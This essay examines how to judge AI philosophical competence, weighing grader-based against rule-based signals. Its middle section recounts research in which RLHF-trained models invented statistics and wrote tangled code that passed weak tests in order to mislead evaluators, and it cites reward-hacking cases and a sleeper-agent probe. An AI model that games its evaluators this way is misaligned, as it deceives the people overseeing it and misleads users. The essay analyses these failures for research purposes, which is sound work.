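# Judge-mediated and judge-independent signals of philosophical competence in AI

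## What counts as a signal, and who or what checks it

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have neither an accessible answer key nor an agreed method for settling them. Examples include whether an insect's pain matters morally and how an agent should choose when someone has already predicted its choice. Some writers would like AI systems to answer such questions, and would act on the answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics) favors handing important decisions to AI, partly because AI might become better at philosophy than people are. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith hopes for much less, but he too expects AI systems to extend human concepts such as honesty and manipulation to new cases, which he counts as philosophical work.

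Anyone who plans to rely on an AI in this way needs a signal, an observable result that they can take as evidence of philosophical competence. The signal could be a philosopher's grade or a clean pass on a test for contradictions. The grade depends on somebody finding the output good, but the test result doesn't if a program runs the test by a fixed rule. This difference matters more when someone is trying to raise the score, as AI developers do when they train their systems.

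### No answer key and no agreed method

Philosophers often propose an analysis of a concept and then test it on cases, as Carlsmith describes. For example, they might analyze knowledge as justified true belief, then consider a woman who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most people hesitate to say that she knows the time. Philosophers respond to such conflicts by revising the analysis or the intuition until their principles and intuitions fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Two careful philosophers can reach different equilibria, and the procedure can't then determine which of them is right.

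Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has written about this problem for years. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) suggests that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no other established method. He adds that a person working alone is unlikely to reach justified confidence on many of these questions, even in a lifetime. A commenter at Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, quotes the claim that credible disagreement has persisted for millennia on every significant philosophical subject. That is surely a little too strong, but a weaker version would still support Dai's point. A marker also needs a standard to mark against, and according to *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom*, philosophy has no working definition by which to call a given attempt a success or a failure.

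Bentham's Bulldog disagrees and holds that philosophers already know quite a lot, such as that logical positivism (roughly, the doctrine that a statement has no factual meaning unless observation could test it) is false. If he is right, a short answer key exists after all. But his list also includes his own answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how likely a sleeper should think it is that a coin landed heads when the toss determines how often an experimenter wakes her. He invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example, and a list that changes with the reader is not much use for scoring an AI.

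*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) reconstructs the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is one more science, whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another's. If so, an AI that could do the rest of science should manage philosophy too, and signals of competence in science might also reveal competence in philosophy. The post nonetheless considers Dai more likely to be right, though without much confidence. A reply beneath it gives what seems the best reason. Mathematics has logic and set theory as a formal statement of what counts as correct, and science has at least Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for predicting from data. Both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing close to either. This problem remains even if philosophy is a science, because a program can only check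 work against a standard that somebody has managed to write down.

### Would anyone notice a bad philosopher?

Philosophy has no answer key, and Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, doubts that people can partly make up for this by recognizing bad philosophy on sight. He compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators of the time often gave six fingers or two thumbs. Dai expected that problem to get easier because anyone can spot a bad hand in a second, people understand the anatomy, and developers can always photograph more hands. He later remarked under the post that the hands had become a lot better. Philosophy has none of these three advantages, and it shares the features that made hands difficult: good examples are scarce, they form a tiny share of the training data, and plenty of unhelpful material is labeled "philosophy".

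A commenter pressed Dai on whether experts can recognize good philosophy and collecting it merely takes effort, or whether nobody has a clear enough idea of "good" to make such a collection possible. Dai gave some credence to both. The difference matters for measuring competence, because a patient expert could judge it reasonably well in the first case but would have no standard to judge by in the second.

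Dai worries that an AI could be poor at philosophy but good at finding arguments that look right to people, who would then not find out that it was poor. Philosophy might be unusually hard for machine learning to pick up, or a system might learn it from its training text and then lose it through approval optimization, which means training or selecting an AI so that judges rate its outputs more highly. In a January 2026 reply to Carlsmith's essay, he made the related point that an AI may lack important parts of human philosophy even if it "superficially looks philosophically competent".

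A commenter on the post about hands took the opposing view, arguing that deception by an AI may be hard to detect but philosophical incompetence should be easy to notice, and that people will not willingly hand power to systems they know to be incompetent. Nobody, the commenter said, would employ an AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. The commenter allowed that philosophy might be hard to evaluate, but asked why that should be more pressing than the same difficulty elsewhere, such as with economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that a civilization can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

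That answer addresses the stakes but not the claim about noticing. The mathematician example is weaker than it looks, however, because people discover that an AI is bad at mathematics by checking its mathematics, and it is disputed whether philosophy can be checked in a similar way. Bentham's Bulldog better supports the commenter's side by arguing that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher, did excellent work, even though they couldn't do it themselves. This seems right for Parfit, who was trying to get the answer right. It is less clear whether readers can judge text that a training process has shaped to resemble excellent work, and the Parfit example doesn't settle this.

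In another exchange in the thread about hands, one commenter suspected that the generators' landscapes were just as wrong as their hands, and that people are only better at noticing errors in hands. Another pointed out that readers regularly miss gross errors in illustrations, such as a figure with two left hands. If noticing errors depends this much on what the viewer is sensitive to, the optimistic commenter is probably right about crude incompetence but has shown little about subtle incompetence. Dai was worried about the subtle kind. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy, so their weakness did little harm. He feared a later stage when the systems would seem to have improved more than they had, many people would start to trust them, and those people would be hard to dissuade.

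### Philosophy compared with forecasts and safety arguments

Other kinds of work are hard to evaluate too. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean all research that is hard to check with empirical feedback or formal methods, including long-range forecasting and much of AI safety. He also finds a reason to think philosophy is harder to evaluate than the rest.

When we can't yet check the claim we care about, we can sometimes check similar ones. Nobody can grade a forecast of several years of AI development in the year it appears, but we can grade the same forecaster's shorter-range predictions, or predictions made long ago. Similarly, a company might write a safety case, an argument that a new system will not cause a catastrophe when deployed. Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is a poor way to test that argument, but we can look at how well arguments of the same type held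 up for systems where less was at stake.

Philosophy, and especially ethics, has no small questions whose answers can soon be checked to test the reasoning behind large ones. As Carlsmith puts it, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". Researchers can observe how moral opinion shifts and where it settles, but this doesn't show whether it settled in the right place, and Carlsmith does not think that consensus feels much like ground truth (a known correct answer against which one can score an output). He says only that philosophy may pose unique challenges, and he thinks most of the tools for other conceptual research will still be useful.

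One could deny the premise, as a commenter did in the discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). The commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so good philosophy needs feedback from the world, such as that from building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions anybody had cleared up this way. The reply described better practical decisions and a better understanding of one's own values, but named no disputed question that such experience had settled. The commenter may well be right that contact with reality makes people better thinkers, but that would be evidence about the thinker and not about the answers, which were Carlsmith's concern.

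### Sorting signals with three questions

We can't check outputs against known answers, so we have to score them some other way. A judge is a person or AI model whose assessment of an output's quality determines its score. A signal is judge-mediated if its value depends on a judge's assessment of how good or convincing the output is. A signal is judge-independent if a program or person computes it by a rule fixed before anyone sees the output, without assessing how convincing the output is.

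"Judge-mediated" and "judge-independent" are descriptive labels, not established terms. The closest common terms are "verifiable" and "unverifiable", which Bentham's Bulldog uses, but those classify questions by whether anyone can check the answers. The labels here classify evidence about the AI, so the two divisions don't always match. For example, a program can verify that an AI answered "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday when asked whether eating meat is wrong, even though nobody can verify which answer is correct.

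Three questions are usually enough to place a signal:

1. Does anyone or anything, at any step of the scoring, assess how good or convincing this output is?
2. Did anyone train the checker itself on such assessments?
3. Did people choose the rule before they saw the output, or after?

A signal is judge-independent if the answers are no, no and before. Any other answer brings a judge in somewhere.

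The question about training is needed because software can be a judge. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems for competence, developers improve the systems accordingly, and the improved systems grade the next generation, and so on. After a few generations, no person reads the outputs, but every grade still derives from what some philosophers once found impressive. Forethought published the proposal and had Bentham's Bulldog on its podcast, where the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

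The question about timing guards against a less obvious way for someone's opinion to affect the score. For example, a laboratory might run an AI's essay through a contradiction checker, find two contradictions, like the essay anyway, and decide to count only contradictions within a single paragraph. The revised rule is fully mechanical, but somebody's good opinion of the essay still decided the score.

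A student essay's grade is a judge-mediated signal, because the teacher's assessment is the score. Things other than quality can affect that assessment. Matthew Braham, who teaches ethics, described this in the comments to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Marking short exam answers by hand, he noticed that he was lenient with clean, elegant handwriting and harsh with scrawl, and that he had runs of leniency and runs of harshness. Handwriting here is a case of appeal, which is anything in an output that raises a judge's rating without making the output better. Braham then had the AI model Claude draw up model answers and a marking scheme, and reports that across 49 scripts Claude did better than he had. This is one teacher's anecdote about one exam question, but even if it held generally and Claude were a steadier judge than a tired lecturer,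 the grade would still be judge-mediated.

A multiple-choice logic test gives the opposite result. Each item lists some premises and several candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The examiner writes the key in advance, and a scanner counts matches. The student only fills in a bubble, so style can't affect the score. This result depends on how the key was made as well as on the format. If the items were moral dilemmas and the key recorded which answers a panel of ethicists had found most convincing, the scanner would still count matches, but they would be matches with the panel's judgments, and the answer to the question about training would be yes.

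Formal proofs are checked by a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms by fixed rules. The proof's elegance does not affect the result. Dai sees this kind of checking as the great contrast between mathematics and philosophy. In mathematics, producing a proof can settle any debate, possibly after a couple of rounds of finding and repairing flaws, while in philosophy perhaps no fixed number of rounds would be enough. Before a proof assistant can check a philosophical argument, somebody must translate the argument into axioms, and the program does not check the translation.

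The three questions sort signals by whether a judge's impressions can affect them, not by how useful the signals are. A word count passes all three but reveals nothing about philosophy. A philosopher's grade may well be the best evidence available where nobody has been training AI systems to earn high grades, even though it fails the test.

### Mixed signals

Many real signals have a mechanical step inside a judged process. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Daily Nous quotes, describes a journal's acceptance as evidence about evidence: a busy reader has some reason to take a paper's arguments seriously because several experts applied demanding standards and thought it worthy. (A commenter there objects that papers vary dramatically in quality even at top journals.) If an AI were scored by how many of its papers such journals accept, anyone could reproduce the count, but each acceptance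 would still depend on a referee's favorable opinion. Averages of human ratings and tallies of votes depend on judgment in the same way, however precisely they are reported.

A judge-mediated signal can also contain a judge-independent one. For example, a referee might receive an essay whose central derivation a proof assistant has verified, and still have to decide whether the premises are plausible and the topic is worth pursuing. The referee's overall verdict is judge-mediated, because even one judged step allows the essay's appeal to influence the result. An evaluator who reports the verification separately from the grade keeps evidence that does not depend on the referee's taste.

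## Training on human approval

AI developers usually optimize for human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's outputs, and the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Because reading comprehension and programming tasks have known answers, it is much easier to tell there than in philosophy whether RLHF makes the model better or only more convincing.

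Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. They call this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended". In the earlier experiments they compare with their own, researchers caused the misleading behavior on purpose, for example by prompting a model to deceive.

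### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined which option was correct.

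The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific reward imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated answers and arguments of this kind with no time limit. The Chatbot Arena reward imitated the judgments of users of a public website who submit a prompt and choose the better of two models' outputs. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. It observed that its evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so it rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in APPS. This rule's results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those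 verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

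### Approval rose and correctness barely moved

| Setup | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups. The last column most directly measures how misleading the answers were, since it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. People accepted many more of these wrong answers after RLHF than before.

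After training on the task-specific reward, readers were mistaken about a choice between two options 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The scoring explains part of this, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as disagreement with the model, so an unsure reader was scored as mistaken whenever the model was right. Approval in this setup also rose by less than the acceptance of wrong answers would suggest, so readers probably rejected more right answers too.

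The samples were small, but the results are hard to attribute to carelessness or a few gullible evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90% in programming. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. The programmers put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after RLHF, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests.

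The time limit is a more serious worry for the reading task. Few people can read 3,700 words in three minutes, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument, and a reader with more time might have caught much of what they missed. But the people whose judgments went into the task-specific reward had no time limit, and training on that reward produced the largest rise in errors. It seems that training on judgments made without time pressure can still teach a model to fool people who are short of time.

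### What the models learned to do

One reading question was about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model chose the wrong answer and defended it with a vague argument about publishers having more money to invest. After RLHF, it chose the same wrong answer but supported it with invented statistics, with named researchers and sums in the billions. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

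Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The earlier version also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which readers spotted easily. RLHF made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and any fallacies in them subtler. This is discouraging for philosophy, because readers can check a made-up quotation against the passage, but philosophers already have trouble agreeing on whether a consistent argument contains a subtle fallacy.

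In programming, the evaluators had two main ways of catching errors, and training weakened both. They looked for code likely to fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. They also wrote simple tests, and the model's faulty programs tended to pass them. In one case the evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, although the model's earlier attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3%. The earlier program was divided into functions, which made its mistake easy to locate. The later one was written as tangled nested loops, and the evaluator resorted to tests, which the program passed.

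An output can therefore appeal to a judge without being pleasant. The tangled program was unpleasant to read, but it had more appeal in the relevant sense because it did well on whatever the judge looked at.

### Why the gap was visible

The team also tried rewarding correctness itself. The reading model earned its reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. Because the difference lay in what the reward measured, it is hard to blame the original result on reinforcement learning itself or on a faulty setup.

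The reading model trained on correctness was rewarded only for its choice of answer, not for persuasive arguments, and readers often found its explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Someone comparing the two training methods by approval alone could easily have preferred the one that didn't improve the answers.

Wen and colleagues could see this only because they had ground truth. Without the answer key and the unit tests, they would have seen only a 6 to 14 point rise in approval, which any developer would call progress. Developers who distrust a score can usually read a few outputs themselves, but as the paper points out, those outputs can mislead developers just as they mislead other people. Philosophy normally has no ground truth to check against, so an approval score could rise for years without anyone having a second measure to compare it with.

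The experiment shows that the problem can arise under a standard training method without anyone trying to produce it, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in current systems. The models it used, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small, with about seven billion parameters each. A more capable model has more real ability for training to bring out, and probably more ways of being persuasive. The experiment doesn't show which of these grows faster.

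### A model of selecting for a judge's score

A simple calculation shows how a judge who is partly right can still favor the wrong outputs. Suppose that

score = quality + λ × appeal,

where λ (lambda) is how strongly the judge responds to appeal. Suppose too that quality and appeal vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An AI writes 1,000 outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

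The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + λ²), so the winner's score averages 3.24 × √(1 + λ²). The winner's quality averages 3.24 ÷ √(1 + λ²), and its appeal averages λ times that.

At λ = 1, where the judge weights quality and appeal equally, the winner averages 2.29 in each, which is still an excellent output. At λ = 3, the winner averages only 1.03 in quality and 3.08 in appeal. The judge's score has gone up by about 10 points, roughly 9 of which come from appeal.

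Suppose the developer instead selects with a mechanical check that ignores appeal but covers only part of what makes an output good. If that part accounts for a fraction c of the variance in quality and is independent of the rest, the winner's quality averages 3.24 × √c. Its appeal averages 0, as does every aspect of its quality that the check doesn't cover.

| How the developer picks one of 1,000 outputs | Winner's average quality | Winner's average appeal |
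|---|---|---|
| Judge who ignores appeal (λ = 0) | 3.24 | 0 |
| Judge with λ = 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Judge with λ = 3 | 1.03 | 3.08 |
| Check covering half of quality | 2.29 | 0 |
| Check covering a tenth of quality | 1.03 | 0 |

A check that covers a tenth of overall quality selects for it exactly as well as a judge with λ = 3. The check's winner is also no more seductive than an average output, which makes it easier for the next reader to judge fairly. But if the check covers only a hundredth of quality, its winner's quality averages only 0.32, and even the easily swayed judge selects better. Whether mechanical checks are the better choice for philosophy therefore depends on how much of philosophy they cover and how easily the available judges are swayed, and nobody has good numbers for either.

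These results depend heavily on the assumption that quality and appeal are independent. Clear writing helps a reader and may also go with clear thinking, in which case the two would be positively correlated. With a correlation of one third, the λ = 3 judge's winner averages 1.87 in quality, compared with 1.03 under independence. With a correlation of minus one third, the gain in quality vanishes, and with anything more negative, selection does worse than picking at random. A negative correlation is plausible in philosophy, because a careless answer to a hard question can sound sure, while a careful one may have to admit that two considerations conflict and that the author can't say which is stronger.

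### Why training is worse than selection

Selection is limited because the developer can only keep outputs the AI has already written. Going from 1,000 outputs to a million raises the expected best from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to about 4.86, a 50% increase for a thousand times as many outputs. As long as quality and appeal are independent, selection also can't raise appeal without raising quality somewhat. Even the output chosen by a judge with λ = 3 is of better than average quality.

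Training removes both protections. It changes what the AI tends to write, so an output that was once unusually appealing can become typical, and further training starts from there. Training can also raise appeal without raising quality. A model that can't work out the right answer to a question may not learn it from more training, but it can still learn to invent more convincing statistics. When quality is hard to improve and appeal is easy to improve, nearly all of the gain in score can come from appeal. Training can also produce tricks that were absent from the original 1,000 outputs.

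Wen and colleagues' results look more like this than like selection. In the selection model, if quality and appeal are uncorrelated, quality always rises somewhat, however much weight the judge gives to appeal. In the experiment, approval rose substantially while correctness barely changed. The match is loose, because a small improvement would be hard to detect with 250 questions per task.

Looking inside the trained model did not solve the problem either. A probe is a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for instance, whether its output is faulty. Earlier researchers had used one to detect bad behavior in a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, it did little better than guessing,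 so success at detecting planted deception is weak evidence that probes can detect persuasive errors of this kind. The sleeper agent may have had some internal trace of its intended misbehavior that a model drifting toward persuasive errors lacks, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Should plausibility be a training target?

If training for approval is this risky, developers need something else to train on. Dai argued about this with another commenter in the spring of 2024 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. They were commenting on a review of the Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe, Christopher Langan's theory of everything, which has its own difficult vocabulary. One comment described a premonition of desperately trying, in a few years, to evaluate complex philosophical constructs from a superintelligent AI that might or might not be competent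 at philosophy. The reply said that, luckily, we can train AIs to give answers that sound plausible to humans.

Dai guessed that this was a joke but answered it anyway. He said such training would make it even harder to tell whether an AI was competent. He wasn't totally sure, because he was confused about the nature of philosophy, but he thought the training was definitely a bad idea given our current state of knowledge.

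"How else will you train your AI?" the commenter asked, and listed alternatives. Developers could train a model to imitate a huge amount of human writing and then prompt it to imitate human philosophy. This was a reasonable baseline, but the commenter expected it to fall clearly short without further optimization, and human writing is partly shaped by what people find plausible. Developers could also train on questions where people are confident of the answer and hope that the ability generalizes. They could build an AI that is aligned "in some deep and true sense" and able to report on its own thinking, and then ask it, but this was unlikely to be feasible for the first very powerful systems. The commenter also considered consistency checks, which he or she regarded as another test of plausibility, and environments in which good philosophy would be useful for something else.

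The commenter argued that all of these methods end up optimizing for something like "how good do you think it is". People do this too when they think, by producing ideas and keeping the ones that seem good. On this view, AI training may go wrong because of the gap in ability between the system producing the ideas and the person judging them. There is usually no such gap when one person does both, and closing the gap in AI training would solve some of the core problems.

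Dai replied that people who start out philosophically confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, such as those of the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions, depending on the path they take. Training an AI directly on plausibility therefore gives little assurance that it will arrive at the truth. He preferred to train the AI some other way, with an independent reason to think it will be competent, and only then use plausibility to test for errors in the process. Ideally, he wanted to understand what philosophical reasoning is first, but he thought some of the methods on the commenter's list were better than training directly for plausibility even without that understanding.

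The commenter is right that human judgment comes in somewhere, since people wrote the QuALITY key. But those people were answering questions about a passage and never saw the model's arguments, so a model rewarded for matching their key could not increase its reward by persuading them. This turned out to matter a great deal. Even if every method ultimately relies on somebody's sense of what is plausible, methods can differ in how strongly they reward a model for influencing that sense.

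The commenter's stronger point is about the gap in ability, because a judge as capable as the AI ought to catch more of its tricks. Dai's examples suggest that equal ability wouldn't be enough. Analytic and continental philosophers are presumably about equally clever, and they judge work by people of their own ability, yet the two groups have ended up doing very different philosophy.

The selection model gives a rough idea of the benefit of Dai's plan. Suppose a judge with λ = 3 only discards the half of the outputs they like least. The remaining outputs have an average appeal of 0.76 and an average quality of 0.25, compared with 3.08 and 1.03 when the judge picks the best of 1,000. A test used only to reject outputs applies much less selection pressure, which leaves the judge's impressions more reliable. This advantage can shrink if developers keep retraining the AI until it passes, because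 they are then training it to pass the test.

Even a modest error test can be useful, as another comment on the Langan review illustrates. In *Comment on ‘The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe’* (2024), a reader with a doctorate in programming languages checked whether the "generative grammar" described in Langan's paper was a grammar in more or less the standard sense. The reader concluded that it wasn't, and that the passage was not definite enough to contain a mistake. Other people in the discussion found the theory deep, and one defender maintained that it had a precise structure which readers could see only after absorbing the rest. The test didn't settle whether the theory is any good, but it cast doubt on one claim without requiring a verdict on how impressive the whole theory was.

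Dai's plan also needs an independent reason to believe that the AI is competent, and nobody has one. Without it, plausibility again has to serve both purposes.

He has offered a rough idea for a more active remedy elsewhere. Developers could train one model purely for persuasion, then use the resulting changes in its weights to make another model rely less on persuasive techniques that aren't valid reasoning, perhaps by subtracting those changes. But good arguments are persuasive too, so the subtraction might also remove some good reasoning. Training the persuasive model to argue only for answers known to be false might help separate the invalid techniques from good reasoning, but that would again require ground truth.

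### Unoptimized judges and mechanical loopholes

The same experiment gives reasons to doubt both that judged signals are worthless and that only mechanical ones can be trusted.

The evaluators were students with ten minutes per program, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with true correctness, which is far from perfect but still useful. Their judgments remained informative when Wen and colleagues trained the programming model on correctness instead of human approval. The evaluators became more confident and also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

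Keeping such a judge in reserve is difficult because its weaknesses need to differ from those of the judge used for selection. Suppose a developer selects outputs with one judge and then has a fresh judge score the winner, both with λ = 3. If the two respond to completely different kinds of appeal, the fresh judge's score for the winner averages 1.03, which equals the winner's average quality. If their tastes have a correlation of 0.5, the score averages 5.64, most of which is appeal. The Chatbot Arena result suggests that people's weaknesses overlap a good deal. Training on the preferences of website users who compared chatbots raised the share of wrong answers accepted by Upwork readers from 46.7% to 70.2%, even though the readers were different people with a different task, checking answers.

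One way to get these might be to judge the basic philosophical norms an AI follows, not just its output. A commenter at Forethought argues that epistemology involves more than extrapolating from labeled examples, and that people could also ask whether those norms seem independently plausible. This signal is still judge-mediated, and an AI could learn to display attractive norms as easily as attractive conclusions. But it might catch errors that readers of finished essays would miss, provided that nobody has trained the AI on people's judgments of its norms.

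Mechanical checks also fail when a system finds a loophole in the rule. Wen and colleagues recount two well-known examples in which the score didn't depend on a judge's taste. An AI trained to play a boat game kept circling and hitting the same target because this earned points. Another AI learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

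Those failures were obvious to anyone who looked, because the boat was visibly going in circles. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that a loophole in a mechanical rule can also mislead people. During training, a computer ran two tests on each program, and no person or reward model assessed it. The team had chosen this rule to resemble what evaluators do, but it was still mechanical. After training on it, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, because they relied on the same sort of simple test that the model had learned to pass. The reward that used all the tests for each problem was also mechanical, but it had much less of this effect. The two-test rule kept the judges' taste out of the reward, but it was still a poor measure of whether a program works because the tests were too few and too easy.

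## Readers' approval of machine-written philosophy

Researchers who show people machine-written philosophy rarely have an answer key like the one Wen and colleagues used, so they record how readers respond. A reader may be unable to tell the machine's text from a philosopher's, may prefer the machine's text, or may change their mind after reading it. Each of these responses often occurs without the others, and they are evidence of different things, so any one of them is not necessarily a sign that the machine is good at philosophy.

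### Finding Dennett's answer

Daniel Dennett was an American philosopher best known for his work on consciousness and free will. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested whether people would mistake a language model's philosophical writing for his. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an existing OpenAI model, by training it further on Dennett's works. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Readers tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

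| Readers | Number | Correct | Rough equivalent against one machine answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 77% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% | 75% |
| Lay people | 98 | 24% | 55% |

The lay people had a slightly different task. They each saw five questions and tried to pick out the answer written by a human philosopher, not by Dennett in particular. They got 1.20 right on average.

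The last column is a rough conversion, not the team's own figure. It assumes that the answers' apparent authenticity varies along a bell curve and that the reader picks the one that seems most authentic. The reader has to pick Dennett's answer over four machine answers, so a score of 51% reflects better discrimination than it seems to. The experts still scored far below the 80% the team had expected, and on two of the ten questions they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

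The experts knew Dennett's work and could study the answers for as long as they liked. If they had scored 20%, that would have been strong evidence that the machine's answers had whatever merits experts can recognize in his. The lay readers' near-chance score is much weaker evidence, because they may not have been able to recognize much of what was good in Dennett's answers.

Even with expert readers, imitation could explain much of the result. Dennett had published his views for decades, and a model trained on his works can pick up his phrasing and conclusions without being able to work out what to think about a question he never discussed. The experiment's answer key recorded who wrote each answer, not which answer was right. A model's success at passing for Dennett is therefore a judge-mediated signal, and the judge assesses resemblance. Failure would be poor evidence too, since a model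 that reasoned much better than Dennett might be easy to pick out.

*From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models in research, nonetheless concludes from the Dennett result that such models can replicate philosophical reasoning. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A current model would presumably imitate Dennett better than GPT-3 did, but the same doubt would apply to its higher score.

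*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) gives a clearer idea of what readers base their judgments on. In the study, 153 people read short justifications for choices in moral and non-moral scenarios, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They earned a small bonus each time they correctly said whether a human or an AI had written the justification. They were right 64% of the time with the older of two models and 71% with the newer one, where chance would give 50%. Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted their guesses. A typo is reasonable evidence of a human writer but not of how good the reasoning is. The study came out in August 2026, but its models belong to the GPT-3.5 family and are nearly as dated as the Dennett model.

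### Preferring the machine's advice

Readers can recognize a machine's text and still prefer it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reproduces, the participants rated GPT-4's reasoning above the humans' on almost every dimension, then identified the source at well above chance. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. It also notes that the study used only ten pairs of answers and that undergraduates wrote the human ones. Being rated above undergraduates is fairly weak evidence of moral expertise.

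*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. Nine hundred participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly.

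An earlier version of the paper had the bolder title *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* and claimed, in a passage Scientific American quoted, that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The word "perceived" in the published title is an improvement, because the team measured perceptions.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) repeated the comparison with better controls in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They point out that GPT-4o's training data covered at least part of the period when the earlier study's columns were published, so the model may already have seen some of Appiah's answers. They used 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample so that the two sets of advice would read alike.

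In a pilot study, participants who saw both pieces of advice without labels chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Lay people chose it 59.6% of the time and MBA students 51.3%. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. In the main study, which had 642 participants, those who saw the advice unlabeled chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the unlabeled AI advice scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

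When other participants read the same texts with the sources shown, Appiah led by 0.28 points. The labels shifted the comparison by about 0.4 points, several times the gap between the unlabeled texts. Garcia and colleagues similarly found that people agreed more with judgments they believed were human, regardless of who had written them. Considering the source can be reasonable, since a good track record is evidence, but a rating that moves this much with the label is a poor way to detect small differences in the reasoning.

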